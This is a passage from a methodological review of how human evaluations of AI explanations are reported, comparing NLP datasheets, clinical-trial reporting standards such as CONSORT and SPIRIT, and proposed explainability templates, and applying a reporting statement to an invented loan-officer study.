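If researchers completed this part of the form for a study that asked only "Is this a good explanation?", they would have to write "no name given" under name and "no definition given" under definition. Readers would immediately see that the evaluation was vague, although the form wouldn't prevent researchers from running it.

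Version 3.0 also requires researchers to match their criterion to one in a standard list called QCET. They must base the match first on the question participants answered, then on the interface, the definition and the training, and only then on the name. This order is sensible because participants respond to the question they are asked, whatever the researchers call the result. By this rule, the LIME experiment in which workers chose between two classifiers would not count as a test of trust just because the paper used the word "trust".

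However, the form suits ratings better than tasks. In forward simulation, participants only need to predict the model's output, so researchers who know exactly which property they want to test may have no reason to tell them what it is. The researchers could then correctly answer "No name given" even though their study is well defined. A form for explanation research should therefore ask separately what the researchers intended to measure and what participants saw.

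The questions about criteria also don't require evidence that the measure captures the criterion. A researcher could define trust as an attitude, report measuring it by asking participants how clear the heatmap is, and still fill in every answer.

### Use of the datasheet in reproduction studies

HEDS has been used most in ReproNLP, a series of exercises in which teams repeat earlier human evaluations to see whether they get similar results. The series began in 2021 under the name ReproGen. The organisers complete a datasheet for the original study, and the team that repeats it completes one for the repeat. Comparing the sheets shows whether the two experiments had the same design, which matters because a different result means little if the participants answered a different question.

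One of these exercises, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), repeated part of a 2020 study of texts that explain fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, participants ranked three explanations by "coverage", one a reference text and two from models. The rankings differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same conclusions.

Agreement between the two rankings shows that the result was repeatable, but not that participants were judging coverage. The rankings would also agree if, for example, people in both studies preferred longer texts. Later researchers might notice such a problem if the criterion is named and defined, while repeating the experiment with the same question may reproduce it.

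There is little evidence of how many researchers use HEDS outside these exercises. Belz and Thomson describe its use as extensive but mention mainly ReproGen and ReproNLP, where completing the sheet is part of the work. The online tool saves the completed form only on the researcher's own computer, so there is no central record of use. Belz and Thomson also acknowledge that the form takes considerable time, especially on first use, and that publishing very little detail about human evaluations is still the norm.

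### Reporting since 2020

*Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a more recent review by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of whether reporting improved. The reviewers checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. They looked for 20 facts in each paper and gave credit for even incomplete information.

| What Mei and colleagues looked for | Share of papers that reported it |
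|---|---|
| The quality evaluated | 98% |
| Number of texts evaluated | 85% |
| Number of participants | 77% |
| Guidelines for participants | About half |
| A reason for choosing the qualities | About half |
| Payment | 29% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The typical paper reported only 7 of the 20 facts. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to need 15 or 16 of them, since not every fact applies to every design.

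About a quarter of the earlier papers did not name their criteria, according to Howcroft and colleagues. The 98% may overstate the improvement since then, because Mei and colleagues count "preference" as a quality. A paper that says only that participants chose the text they preferred would pass, as would most of the explanation studies that asked which of two explanations was better. None of the 20 facts in the published summary is simply a definition of the quality, so we cannot tell from the review whether definitions are still missing as often as before.

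The evidence on instructions is somewhat better. Howcroft and colleagues found that papers almost never included them, while Mei and colleagues found guidelines in about half. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) falls between the two. It found 677 papers from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned human or manual evaluation and extracted 227 sets of guidelines, about one for every three papers. The three reviews used different conferences and search methods, so the trend is uncertain, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap between "almost never" and "about half".

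Even if reporting improved, HEDS may not be the reason, because over the same period conferences introduced checklists and researchers began routinely attaching long appendices. Mei and colleagues are sceptical of both checklists and datasheets, because authors fill them in without outside verification and reviewers rarely check the answers.

Their own paper shows why someone needs to check the content. They recommend a sample paragraph about their own study as a minimum template for reporting. That paragraph says their annotators agreed on 73% of the yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives the figure as 81%. A checklist that records only whether agreement is reported would mark "yes" for both passages and miss the discrepancy.

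One clear benefit of standard names has been to help reviewers. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the criteria in thousands of papers into QCET's 111 categories, adding six to fill gaps. Two people rated the quality of a sample of these matches at 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. These ratings are much more encouraging than an alpha of 0.12, although approving a suggested match is easier than choosing the same category independently. The models also worked from the criteria they had extracted from each paper. If a paper reports only "fluency", no sorting method can recover which of the 15 meanings its authors meant.

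Yang and colleagues also found that the share of text-generation papers with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Authors who use a model as a judge still have to say which quality it judged, so a standard that covers only human participants would miss a growing share of evaluations.

### How trials specify an outcome

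In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the outcomes. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists the facts that authors should include when they report such a trial. The latest version has 30 items. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how its developers surveyed 317 people, including statisticians, journal editors and patients, over three rounds and then settled the wording with a panel of experts.

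An outcome in a trial is what the researchers compare between the groups. They normally choose one as the primary outcome, use it to work out how many patients they need, and base their main conclusion on it. The others are secondary. Authors have to list both kinds as they specified them in advance. A separate extension of CONSORT covered outcomes in more detail, and the developers merged its central items into CONSORT 2025.

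Authors must give four details to specify an outcome completely. The table shows them for an invented antidepressant trial and for a forward simulation study like Hase and Bansal's.

| Detail | Antidepressant trial | Forward simulation study |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement variable | Total score on a named depression questionnaire | Whether each prediction of the model's output is correct |
| Analysis metric | Change since the start of treatment | Change since the round without explanations |
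| Method of aggregation | Mean across patients | Mean across participants |
| Time point | After 12 weeks | Immediately after studying the explanations |

Changing any row produces a different outcome. The antidepressant researchers could use the final score instead of the change, report the share of patients who improved by half instead of averaging, or measure after 6 or 24 weeks. Two metrics, two methods of aggregation and three time points give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 outcomes from one questionnaire. Researchers who choose among them after seeing the data have 12 chances to find a favourable result, although the 12 results would usually be correlated.

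A rule that fixes the time point of measurement in advance would also help explanation research. In a study like Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment, it would settle whether the practice score or the test score counts.

But the four details specify a measure rather than a property. The word "comprehensibility" does not appear in the last column of the table. Omitting the property is often harmless in trials, because everyone knows what a blood pressure reading or a death means. Medical researchers more often name a broad area of health without saying how they will measure it. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of trials, it is inappropriate to enter only "pain" or "depression" as the title of an outcome, according to *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*. Explanation researchers need to report both the property and the measure, since some name trust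 without giving the question they asked, and others give only the question.

The closest medical parallel to that second gap is the surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for something patients care about, as blood pressure does for the risk of a stroke. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* provides a checklist for researchers planning a trial around one. They must say why they are using a surrogate, which others they considered, and what evidence, "or lack thereof", supports its validity for the treatment and patients in the trial.

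HEDS leaves out the question of what evidence supports a surrogate measure, which explanation researchers could adopt almost unchanged. Forward simulation is a surrogate when researchers use it to predict how well people will make decisions with an explanation, and the meals study suggests that it can be a poor one. Requiring authors to state the evidence for their surrogate might at least help them notice when they have none.

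### Outcomes that changed after the trial began

Specifying an outcome in advance is useful only if researchers keep to it or admit that they changed it. Under CONSORT, authors must report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they had not planned, and give the reason. Some changes are reasonable. In one trial quoted in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the researchers added hospital admissions to the primary outcome because too few patients had died for them to complete the study as planned.

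The same document summarises two comparisons of trial reports with the plans behind them. In 62% of 102 trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Primary outcomes differed between plan and report in 40% of 48 Canadian trials. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change. Both comparisons appeared in 2004, before leading medical journals began to require registration in advance, so they can't show whether the rules solved the problem.

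The COMPare project, run by researchers at Oxford, tested whether five leading journals that had endorsed CONSORT enforced its rules. It compared new trial reports in those journals with each trial's registered or published plan. Of the 67 reports, 58 left out planned outcomes or added unplanned ones without disclosing the change. The team wrote to the journals about all 58.

Some of the trials' authors objected to how the project counted outcomes. *COMPare*, a paper about their replies, describes a dispute over a trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The project treated each time point as a separate outcome and counted 21 that the researchers had not specified in advance. The researchers replied that this exaggerated the amount of outcome switching. The project answered that under CONSORT an outcome includes its time point.

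Under a strict reading of the rule, the project was right. But adding a measurement at 18 months to a series that already runs to 24 months is a much smaller departure than replacing the primary outcome, and both count equally in a raw tally. The finding that 58 trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy is therefore strong evidence that journals did not enforce their rules, but weaker evidence that the trials' main conclusions were wrong.

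More worryingly, discrepancies in primary outcomes tend to favour statistically significant results, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers trial plans. Even in a field with decades of rules, many researchers begin a study without committing to a main measure. The same paper reports that 18% of plans approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, and 25% in Denmark, named no primary outcome.

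### Whether requirements change what authors report

The main evidence on CONSORT itself is a Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012), which combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Hopewell and colleagues summarise it as showing that authors reported 25 of the 27 items examined more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. But only five of those differences were statistically significant in the review, so "25 of 27" overstates the evidence.

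Endorsing journals may also attract more experienced authors or employ more statisticians, and either could improve reporting without a checklist. Hopewell and colleagues accept that the review cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference. "Endorsement" also covers practices ranging from a line in the instructions for authors to an editor returning incomplete manuscripts, and grouping these together would dilute the effect of real enforcement.

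Reporting on patient involvement allows a clearer comparison because some journals require a statement about it. Since 2014, *The BMJ* has required authors to say whether patients helped to design or run the study, and the publisher extended the rule to its other journals in 2018. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, about 80% of the trial reports examined in these journals had a section on patient involvement. Without such a rule, estimates range from 0% to 5%.

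The difference is far too large to come from the kind of author who submits to these journals, so the requirement clearly made people write the statement. It may not have made them involve patients, since only about 40% of the sections reported any involvement. The other 60% are still useful because they reported that there was none, whereas if a paper doesn't mention patient involvement, readers can't tell whether there was none or the authors forgot to report it.

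Requiring authors to state which property they tested would probably work the same way. Most would supply a statement, and some would have to write that they had no particular property in mind. The requirement alone would not make them choose a better measure.

### Early clinical studies of AI systems

DECIDE-AI, a medical guideline published in 2022, comes closer to explanation research because it concerns how people use AI. It covers early studies in which clinicians use an AI system to help make decisions about real patients, usually before a large trial. Authors must describe the system's intended use and users, how it presented its outputs, how they identified errors, and how they evaluated its usability and the time users needed to learn it.

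They must also report how much users agreed with the system, and describe cases where users did not follow its recommendations or changed their minds because of them. Explanation researchers need to report these separately too, because agreement alone can make users seem to rely on the system more than they do.

These items mostly cover the whole system, so authors can meet them without showing what an explanation contributed or saying whether it was meant to help clinicians understand the model or catch its mistakes. A standard for explanation studies would need to require both.

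### Which lessons carry over

The text-generation reviews support asking separately for the property's name, its definition and the exact question. Papers that give the name often omit the other two, though the name is the least informative of the three. All three fit in a few sentences, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit them.

Explanation researchers can adopt two requirements from clinical trials, which are to give the four details of an outcome and to disclose changes. Neither depends on anything specific to medicine, but both depend on a plan that other people can read, and the two fields differ most on this point.

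Trial researchers register their plans publicly. Leading medical journals may reject a trial that was not registered in advance, and regulators examine the evidence before they approve a drug. Explanation research has no dedicated register and no regulator that reviews its user studies. Some researchers register their plans voluntarily, as Baer and colleagues did, and Belz and Thomson recommend completing HEDS before an experiment for the same purpose. Most explanation studies leave no public plan, however, so nobody could repeat the COMPare project's check on them.

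A long checklist adds little work to a clinical trial, which can take years and involve hundreds of patients. A user study at the end of a paper about a new method may take a few days, and its authors would resent a form that took nearly as long. HEDS may suit researchers whose main contribution is the user study, but a standard for everyone would have to be much shorter. Some researchers have written templates for explanation studies, and these vary in length too.

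Conferences could provide part of the enforcement that registers and regulators provide for trials. Many AI papers appear at conferences that already make authors complete checklists, so it would be easy to add a question about which property the study tested. The trial evidence suggests that authors would answer a compulsory question, but the COMPare project suggests that some answers would be wrong unless somebody checked them. Reviewers could do a basic check in a minute or two if authors had to print the exact question they asked participants beside the property's name. They would notice, for example, if the question printed beside "trust" was which heatmap looked clearer.

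## Templates proposed for reporting explanation evaluations

Explanation researchers have proposed several forms and guides, but judging by their designers' descriptions, none clearly requires authors to publish both the name of the property they evaluated and the exact question participants answered. The forms document explanation methods or metrics, not user studies. The guides cover user studies but mostly help researchers plan them rather than decide what to publish.

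### Forms that document an explanation method

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that every explanation method should come with a completed form. It has 36 entries in five groups:

- nine functional entries, such as the kinds of model and data the method works with;
- ten operational entries, such as the intended audience and what they need to know;
- eleven usability entries, such as how brief the explanations are and how truthful they are about the model;
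- four safety entries, such as whether explanations leak information about the training data;
- two validation entries, one for user studies and one for tests without participants.

Sokol and Flach think a method's designers and programmers are best placed to complete its sheet, but anyone who knows the method can do it, even years later. They avoided the word "standard" because they wanted people to complete as much or as little of a sheet as they liked. They also worried that enforcing a standard might slow research.

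Sokol and Flach's sheet has entries for properties, including fidelity, but these describe the method rather than what a particular study tested. Sokol and Flach also discuss how user studies can go wrong, for example when participants who have to pick the best explanation can't reject them all. But the sheet has only one entry for user studies, with no separate places for the question, the participants or the property tested.

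Their completed sheet for LIME lists three tasks under user studies: choosing the classifier that generalises better, improving a classifier's features, and identifying and describing a classifier's irregularities. It leaves the details to the LIME paper. In the last task, the husky and wolf experiment, participants also said whether they trusted the classifier. The entry omits that question, so readers can't tell from it that the experiment measured trust. The sheet does use the word "trust" under the tests without participants, but there it describes the simulated user whose score measured fidelity.

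According to the sheet's audience entry, LIME's explanations of images suit any audience, including people who know nothing about machine learning. But all 27 participants in the husky experiment had a background in machine learning. The sheet needs separate entries for the intended audience and the study participants, so that readers can see whether they match.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "explainability card" for AI-based medical devices. The researchers work at the FDA, which regulates these devices in the US, but they present the card as a starting point for discussion, not a requirement. They do not say who should complete it, though manufacturers would be the obvious choice.

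The descriptive half of the card covers the method, its audience and task, its limitations and its "validation setting". Lago and colleagues mention user studies as an example of what to describe under this last heading, but they don't list the facts to include. The quantitative half covers consistency (similar inputs receive similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

Separating plausibility from fidelity is a clear strength of the card. Lago and colleagues give an example in which the explanation of a tumour diagnosis highlights patient information in the background of a scan. The explanation would be implausible, but it could faithfully show that a flawed classifier was using that information.

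The entry for usefulness is less clear, because Lago and colleagues also use it to cover how easily clinicians can understand the explanation. One manufacturer could report that doctors found the heatmaps easy to interpret, and another that doctors made better diagnoses with them. Both would be reporting "usefulness", although the first result concerns comprehensibility.

Lago and colleagues tested their criteria on two heatmap methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They assessed consistency, plausibility and fidelity but not usefulness, the only one of the four criteria that requires participants, so their case study does not show how to report a user study.

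They also recommend testing the properties in a fixed order and running a user study only if a method passes on consistency, plausibility and fidelity. This would save clinicians' time, but it could eliminate explanations that expose a faulty model. The explanation that highlights patient information, for example, would fail on plausibility before anyone tested whether it helped doctors notice the fault.

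### A form that documents a metric

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, designed the XAI Evaluation Card for papers that introduce a new metric. They reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and identified five recurring problems:

1. Authors introduce metrics without declaring which properties they target.
2. Authors report results without specifying the context in which they are valid.
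3. Few authors test how sensitive or stable a new metric is.
4. Authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
5. Some metrics exist only as definitions, without code.

The missing property is a fault that also occurs in user studies. Gipiškis and Kurasova do not count how many papers have this fault, so their review cannot show how common it is.

The card has 12 fields in four parts, and authors who mark a field as not applicable must briefly say why. Gipiškis and Kurasova completed an example card for the deletion metric, which tests fidelity by removing highly ranked features.

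| Part of the card | What authors enter | Example for the deletion metric |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The metric's name, its target properties with references to definitions, and its level in Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework | Deletion; fidelity; functionally grounded, so no participants |
| Scope and context | The type of model, data and explanation, and the metric's assumptions | Explanations of single outputs for images and text; assumes that the values put in place of removed features do not artificially break the model |
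| Implementation and validation | Code, evidence that the metric works, ways to score well without having the property, and known failures | Code available; scores depend heavily on the replacement values; a method could pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural; correlated features can mislead |
| Relationships and limitations | Agreement with other metrics, which metric to prefer in a conflict and why, and the main limitations | Often used with insertion; preferable when auditors need to know which features the model cannot do without; may measure the model's robustness to missing data instead of fidelity |

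The most useful field for user studies may be "gaming risk", Gipiškis and Kurasova's term for the risk of scoring well without having the property being measured. An author who measured trust with a questionnaire would have to consider that a placebo explanation might raise the score, and one who used forward simulation would have to consider that an explanation can give away the model's output.

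The completed example also has a confusing error in its description of the deletion score, which is the area under a curve showing the model's confidence as features are removed. A lower score is better because the area is small when confidence falls quickly. But Gipiškis and Kurasova write that a method could get a "high" score by making confidence drop, and that a good explanation could get an "artificially low" one if the model could still use a redundant feature. They seem to mean "good" and "bad". A reader who took the words literally would rank methods in the wrong order, and the card has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better. User studies need this field too, since success meant lower trust in the husky experiment and higher ratings in the Grad-CAM experiment.

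Some of the example's other entries are incomplete. The card requires a reference to a definition of the target property, but the example gives none for fidelity. Its entry for validation evidence mentions "empirical studies" without naming any. Busier authors will probably leave similar gaps, since the card's own designers did.

Authors can also use the card for a metric that involves people, because its levels include human-grounded and application-grounded evaluation. But it has no field for the task, the wording of the question or the participants. Suppose one team asks 200 online workers how well they understand a classifier, while another asks 30 students to predict its outputs. Both teams could enter "comprehensibility" and "human-grounded". Readers would not know that one team had measured reported comprehensibility and the other had tested it, unless the metric's name made this clear.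 Authors could mention these details under assumptions or limitations, but the card does not prompt them to.

The other two forms do not reliably fill this gap. Authors could describe the whole study in the Fact Sheet's entry for user studies or under the explainability card's validation setting, but one vague sentence would also complete the form.

### Guides for planning user studies

Guidance written for user studies deals with tasks and participants more directly. *A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI* (Chromik and Schuessler, 2020) reviews how researchers in different disciplines test explanations on people, and groups their choices into task, participants and study design. It describes a task by what participants receive and what they give back. In forward simulation, for example, participants give a prediction, while in a satisfaction study they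 give a rating. If authors reported this information in a sentence, readers could tell the two measures apart whatever names the authors used.

In *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023) turned the taxonomy into a planning procedure with software that generates online questionnaires. Researchers choose from nine goals taken from Chromik and Schuessler: transparency, scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong), trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction, effectiveness, efficiency, education and debugging. The list does not include fidelity. Trust and satisfaction are separate properties, but effectiveness, efficiency and debugging are all kinds of usefulness.

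Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral say researchers should state their goal in advance and register their plan, but their software doesn't require researchers to enter a goal. Researchers specify whether the evaluation is qualitative or quantitative, which of four tasks participants will do and how many questions there will be. They should choose the task with the goal in mind, but they could generate a questionnaire about which explanation is best without deciding what "best" means. The questionnaire does preserve the exact wording of the questions, and it has a section for participants' age, gender, education and level of English.

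In one trial of the framework, Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral chose transparency as the goal and forward simulation as the task. Thirteen volunteers, mainly master's students, classified wines using a smaller or a larger decision tree. They were more accurate but slower with the larger one. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral conclude that the larger tree also led to "greater confidence in the AI system", but confidence is a different property from the one they had chosen in advance, and the results they report for each tree cover only accuracy and response time.

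In a second trial, 38 students said whether the explanations had helped them understand decision trees, whether they were confident in the tool and whether its outputs were predictable. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral interpret the answers as a measure of satisfaction with their framework, but the questions are closer to measuring comprehensibility and trust.

The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues has a more precise vocabulary, defining nearly 40 properties and related factors, such as how difficult a medical case is. It distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. Researchers choose the properties that matter for their users and setting, then look for a way to measure each one. They work out which properties they can measure without asking users, rank the rest by importance and check that the selection fits the study's aims. An appendix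 matches questions from the reviewed studies to the properties they measure. The appendix could be especially useful because most of those studies used their own questionnaires and almost none repeated an earlier study's questions.

Only two of the recommendations are about reporting. One is to give results separately for participants with different levels of experience. In one study in the review, experienced participants gained more from an AI with explanations than from the AI alone, while the least experienced had the largest decline. An overall average could hide both effects. Readers also need to know what kind of experience participants had, but most of the 116 participant groups in the review had no stated level of AI knowledge.

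The other recommendation is to use the framework's name for a property every time, even if this is repetitive. Authors who do this also need to print the definition, because consistent names help only readers who know what they mean. For example, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use "reliance" for a user's willingness to give the system control over a task. They use "explanation power" when people change their decisions after seeing the AI's output or explanation, but many other researchers would call this reliance.

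### What the proposals cover

| Proposal | What it documents | Who completes it | Property | Task and question | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol and Flach | An explanation method | The method's designers, or anyone who knows it | Qualities of the method, not linked to a study | One open entry for user studies | Intended audience |
| Lago and colleagues | An explanation feature in a medical device | Not specified | Consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness | Open description of the validation | Intended audience; user studies can go under validation |
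| Gipiškis and Kurasova | A new metric | The authors who introduce it | Target property, with a reference to its definition | No field | No field |
| Chromik and Schuessler | Choices in designing a user study | Nobody; it is a taxonomy | Goal of the explanation | What participants receive and return | Type of participant |
| Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral | A study plan and questionnaire | Researchers running the study | One or more of nine goals, which the software does not record | One of four tasks, with the exact questions | Age, gender, education and English |
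| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Which properties to measure and how | Nobody; it is a guide | Standard names and definitions | Advice on choosing a measurement | Results by level of experience |

None of these six proposals has the best treatment of both the property and the task. Authors who completed the Evaluation Card would name and define their property but could omit the question, while authors who published a questionnaire from Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral's software would report the question but could omit the property's name and definition. The Human Evaluation Datasheet for generated text covers both the property and the task more fully than any of the six.

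### Evidence of adoption

Chromik and Schuessler's taxonomy has the clearest evidence of use by other researchers. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral built their framework on it, and *Beyond Satisfaction* uses it to declare what the study evaluated, though two papers are not evidence of wide adoption. The taxonomy distinguishes between satisfaction, comprehension and team performance. *Beyond Satisfaction* states that it focuses on satisfaction and comprehension because its explanations were not designed to improve team performance. Many papers lack this kind of statement.

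There is no comparable evidence of adoption for the three forms. The worked examples all come from the forms' own designers, as is normal for papers that introduce a form. Sokol and Flach planned a website where others could submit Fact Sheets, and Lago and colleagues published a journal version of *Evaluating Explainability*, with a title that limits the framework to medical imaging. Neither shows that other people have used the forms.

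The later forms do not seem to build on the earlier ones. Lago and colleagues do not cite the Fact Sheets in their 2025 paper, and Gipiškis and Kurasova cite neither of the other forms. Missing citations are weak evidence of how widely a form is used, but they suggest that explanation researchers have not yet agreed on a common starting point.

To get their card adopted, Gipiškis and Kurasova propose adding it to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use, starting with specialist workshops. Reviewers would check that authors had supplied a card and completed the important fields in enough detail. Gipiškis and Kurasova think making the card compulsory would probably be the strongest way to enforce its use, but they hope authors will start using it voluntarily.

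One proposal for saving authors time is to have a language model fill in the template's factual fields, such as the metric's name and the link to its code. Authors would complete the fields that require judgement, including the target property. A form for user studies should keep this division. A language model could probably suggest a plausible property for almost any study, so if it filled in that field, readers would not find out when the authors had never chosen one.

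## A reporting statement applied to one study

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Researchers show 60 of the bank's loan officers two explanations of the model's outputs. The old one is a bar chart of 20 factors, and the new one gives three reasons in plain English. On a five-point scale, the officers rate the new explanation 4.1 on average and the old one 3.6. The abstract says the new explanation is "more interpretable".

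This study is invented, but its faults are common. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found user studies with missing information about participants, unclear procedures and unspecified measures. It recommends standardised reporting guidelines.

The table shows a statement the loan researchers could have published, with further invented details. Most of its nine items come from existing guidance. For example, *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) summarises advice from van der Waa and colleagues to define an explanation's purpose and choose a measure that suits it. "Synthesis" marks items, or parts of items, that draw on the experiments in earlier sections and have no direct model in the existing templates for user studies.

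| Item | Entry for the loan study | Source of the item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Property and definition | Satisfaction: how content officers say they are with an explanation | Human Evaluation Datasheet; van der Waa and colleagues |
| 2. Why the measure stands for the property | Satisfaction is an opinion, so we asked for it directly. We have no evidence of how reliable our single question is. | SPIRIT-Surrogate; van der Waa and colleagues |
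| 3. Exact question and instructions | "How satisfied are you with this explanation?", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The instructions did not say which explanation was new. | Howcroft and colleagues |
| 4. What participants saw, including whether they saw the model's output | The application, the model's output and one explanation | Chromik and Schuessler; the question about the output is synthesis |
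| 5. What is known about fidelity | Nothing, for either explanation | Synthesis |
| 6. Comparison condition | The old explanation. We had no group without explanations and no placebo. | Eiband and colleagues; Pičulin and colleagues |
| 7. Who took part and whom they represent | 60 officers at one bank, all used to the old explanation. The bank could spare no more. We did not ask about technical background. They may represent the bank's other officers. | *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* |
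| 8. Primary outcome and analysis fixed beforehand | We registered no plan. Each officer rated five applications with each explanation, in random order. We compared each officer's two averages. We collected no other ratings. | CONSORT 2025 |
| 9. Conclusion allowed and conclusions ruled out | These officers were more satisfied with the new explanation. We did not test whether they understood the model better, trusted it more or made better decisions. | *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, for the people covered; the untested properties are synthesis |

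### What the statement adds to the abstract

The first three items would have prevented the claim about interpretability, or at least made it easy to challenge. If the researchers had entered "comprehensibility" as the property, readers would have seen a question about satisfaction two rows below. According to van der Waa and colleagues, self-reports suit subjective properties and behavioural measures suit properties researchers can observe objectively. A rating is therefore a reasonable measure of satisfaction. One officer may like the new explanation because it is short and another because she agrees with it, but both are satisfied.

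The exact wording matters even for this modest claim, since answers to "Is this a good explanation?" could have reflected plausibility instead.

Officers saw the model's output (item 4), so they may also have rated explanations higher when they agreed with the output. This should affect both explanations about equally if officers saw similar applications with each. The study could not have tested whether officers could predict the output, since they already knew it.

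The fidelity entry matters because the new explanation leaves out at least 17 of the factors in the old one. Officers may have preferred it for that reason, but if some of those factors strongly influenced the model, it could be the less faithful explanation.

Item 7 limits the claim to suitable people. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* found that 88.2% of 220 papers gave no reason for their sample size, and 68.2% drew at least one conclusion about people in general. Practical limits count as a reason under the review's criteria, so "the bank could spare no more" would pass, but it wouldn't show that 60 officers were enough.

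The review also recommends that researchers ask about technical background, because it affects how people respond to explanations. Of the 152 studies that targeted only laypeople, 70.4% did not report asking about it. An officer who has studied statistics may find the bar chart clear, so the new explanation might have a smaller advantage at a bank with more such officers.

The review suggests narrowing claims by naming the participants and using the past tense, such as changing "People prefer" to "Participants preferred". Naming the participants is the more useful part of this advice. Another of the review's corrections changes only the tense, from "human users tend" to "human users tended", which still sounds like a claim about everyone.

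Item 8 tells readers how to judge the difference of half a point. Suppose that the differences between officers' two averages have a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% confidence interval is then

$$0.5 \pm 2.0 \times \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.31$$

or 0.19 to 0.81, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 30 officers had rated each explanation instead, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the same averages would give an interval of −0.02 to 1.02. The original abstract is compatible with both designs. A better one would read:

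> Sixty loan officers at one bank were more satisfied with the new explanation than with the old one (4.1 against 3.6 out of 5; 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.19 to 0.81). We did not test whether the new explanation helped them understand the model.

### Extra tasks that would support stronger claims

This study can't support the conclusions ruled out in item 9, but it doesn't show that they are false. The new explanation may well help officers understand the model, and the researchers could find out by adding a task.

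| Claim about the new explanation | Extra task | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the model more comprehensible | Officers study applications with outputs and explanations, then predict the model's outputs for new applications without seeing either | More correct predictions than with the old explanation |
| It increases trust in the model | Officers complete a questionnaire about whether they can depend on the model | Higher trust than with the old explanation |
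| It is more useful for lending decisions | Officers decide on past applications, using the model's output and an explanation | More correct decisions than with the old explanation |

The researchers would need a separate group of officers for each explanation in the prediction task, because an officer who had learned how the model works from the bar chart would still know it when she saw the plain-English reasons. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the test should include many cases the model gets wrong.

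To check whether any increase in trust was justified, the researchers could also give some officers a deliberately poor model, as in the husky and wolf experiment.

The decision task is closest to what the bank presumably cares about, but it is the hardest to score. The bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so the researchers could not check decisions about applicants it had rejected. The study should also include a group that sees the model's output without an explanation.

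### What conference checklists ask

Conferences could add a statement like this to their existing checklists. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without a completed checklist before review. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, rejects papers whose authors systematically fail to point to the relevant sections or justify their answers. Their current questions about human participants cover the following:

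| Subject | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Yes, with screenshots | Yes, with screenshots |
| Payment | Yes | Yes, and whether it was adequate |
| Ethics approval | Yes | Yes |
| Recruitment | No | Yes |
| Consent | No | Yes |
| Demographics | No | Yes |
| Property tested | No | No |
| Preregistration | No | No |

The loan researchers could answer "yes" to every question that applies to them and still call the new explanation "more interpretable". NeurIPS also asks whether a paper's main claims accurately reflect its contributions and scope. A careful reviewer could use this question to challenge the abstract, but its guidance covers how far results generalise, not whether a measure matches the claim.

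In its guidance on limitations, ACL Rolling Review already asks authors who analyse bias which definition of bias they use and whether they state it explicitly, but it doesn't tell them which definition to choose. A similar question for explanation studies could be: "Which property of the explanation did you test, how do you define it, and what exact question or task did participants receive?"

### Whether authors answer carefully

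One objection to a standard is that authors would fill it in mechanically, and there is good evidence that some would. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the ACL checklists published with 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. Main-track authors who answered "no" to a question that applied to them were supposed to explain why, but in 44.9% of these cases they wrote nothing or at most ten words.

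Jinnath and Zhao call these explanations poor or in bad faith based only on their length. But "We recruited no participants beyond the three authors" gives readers the information they need in eight words. The contradictions are stronger evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of main-track papers (the abstract gives 6%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. In 77 papers, for example, they reported no human annotators or participants but then claimed to have reported details about them.

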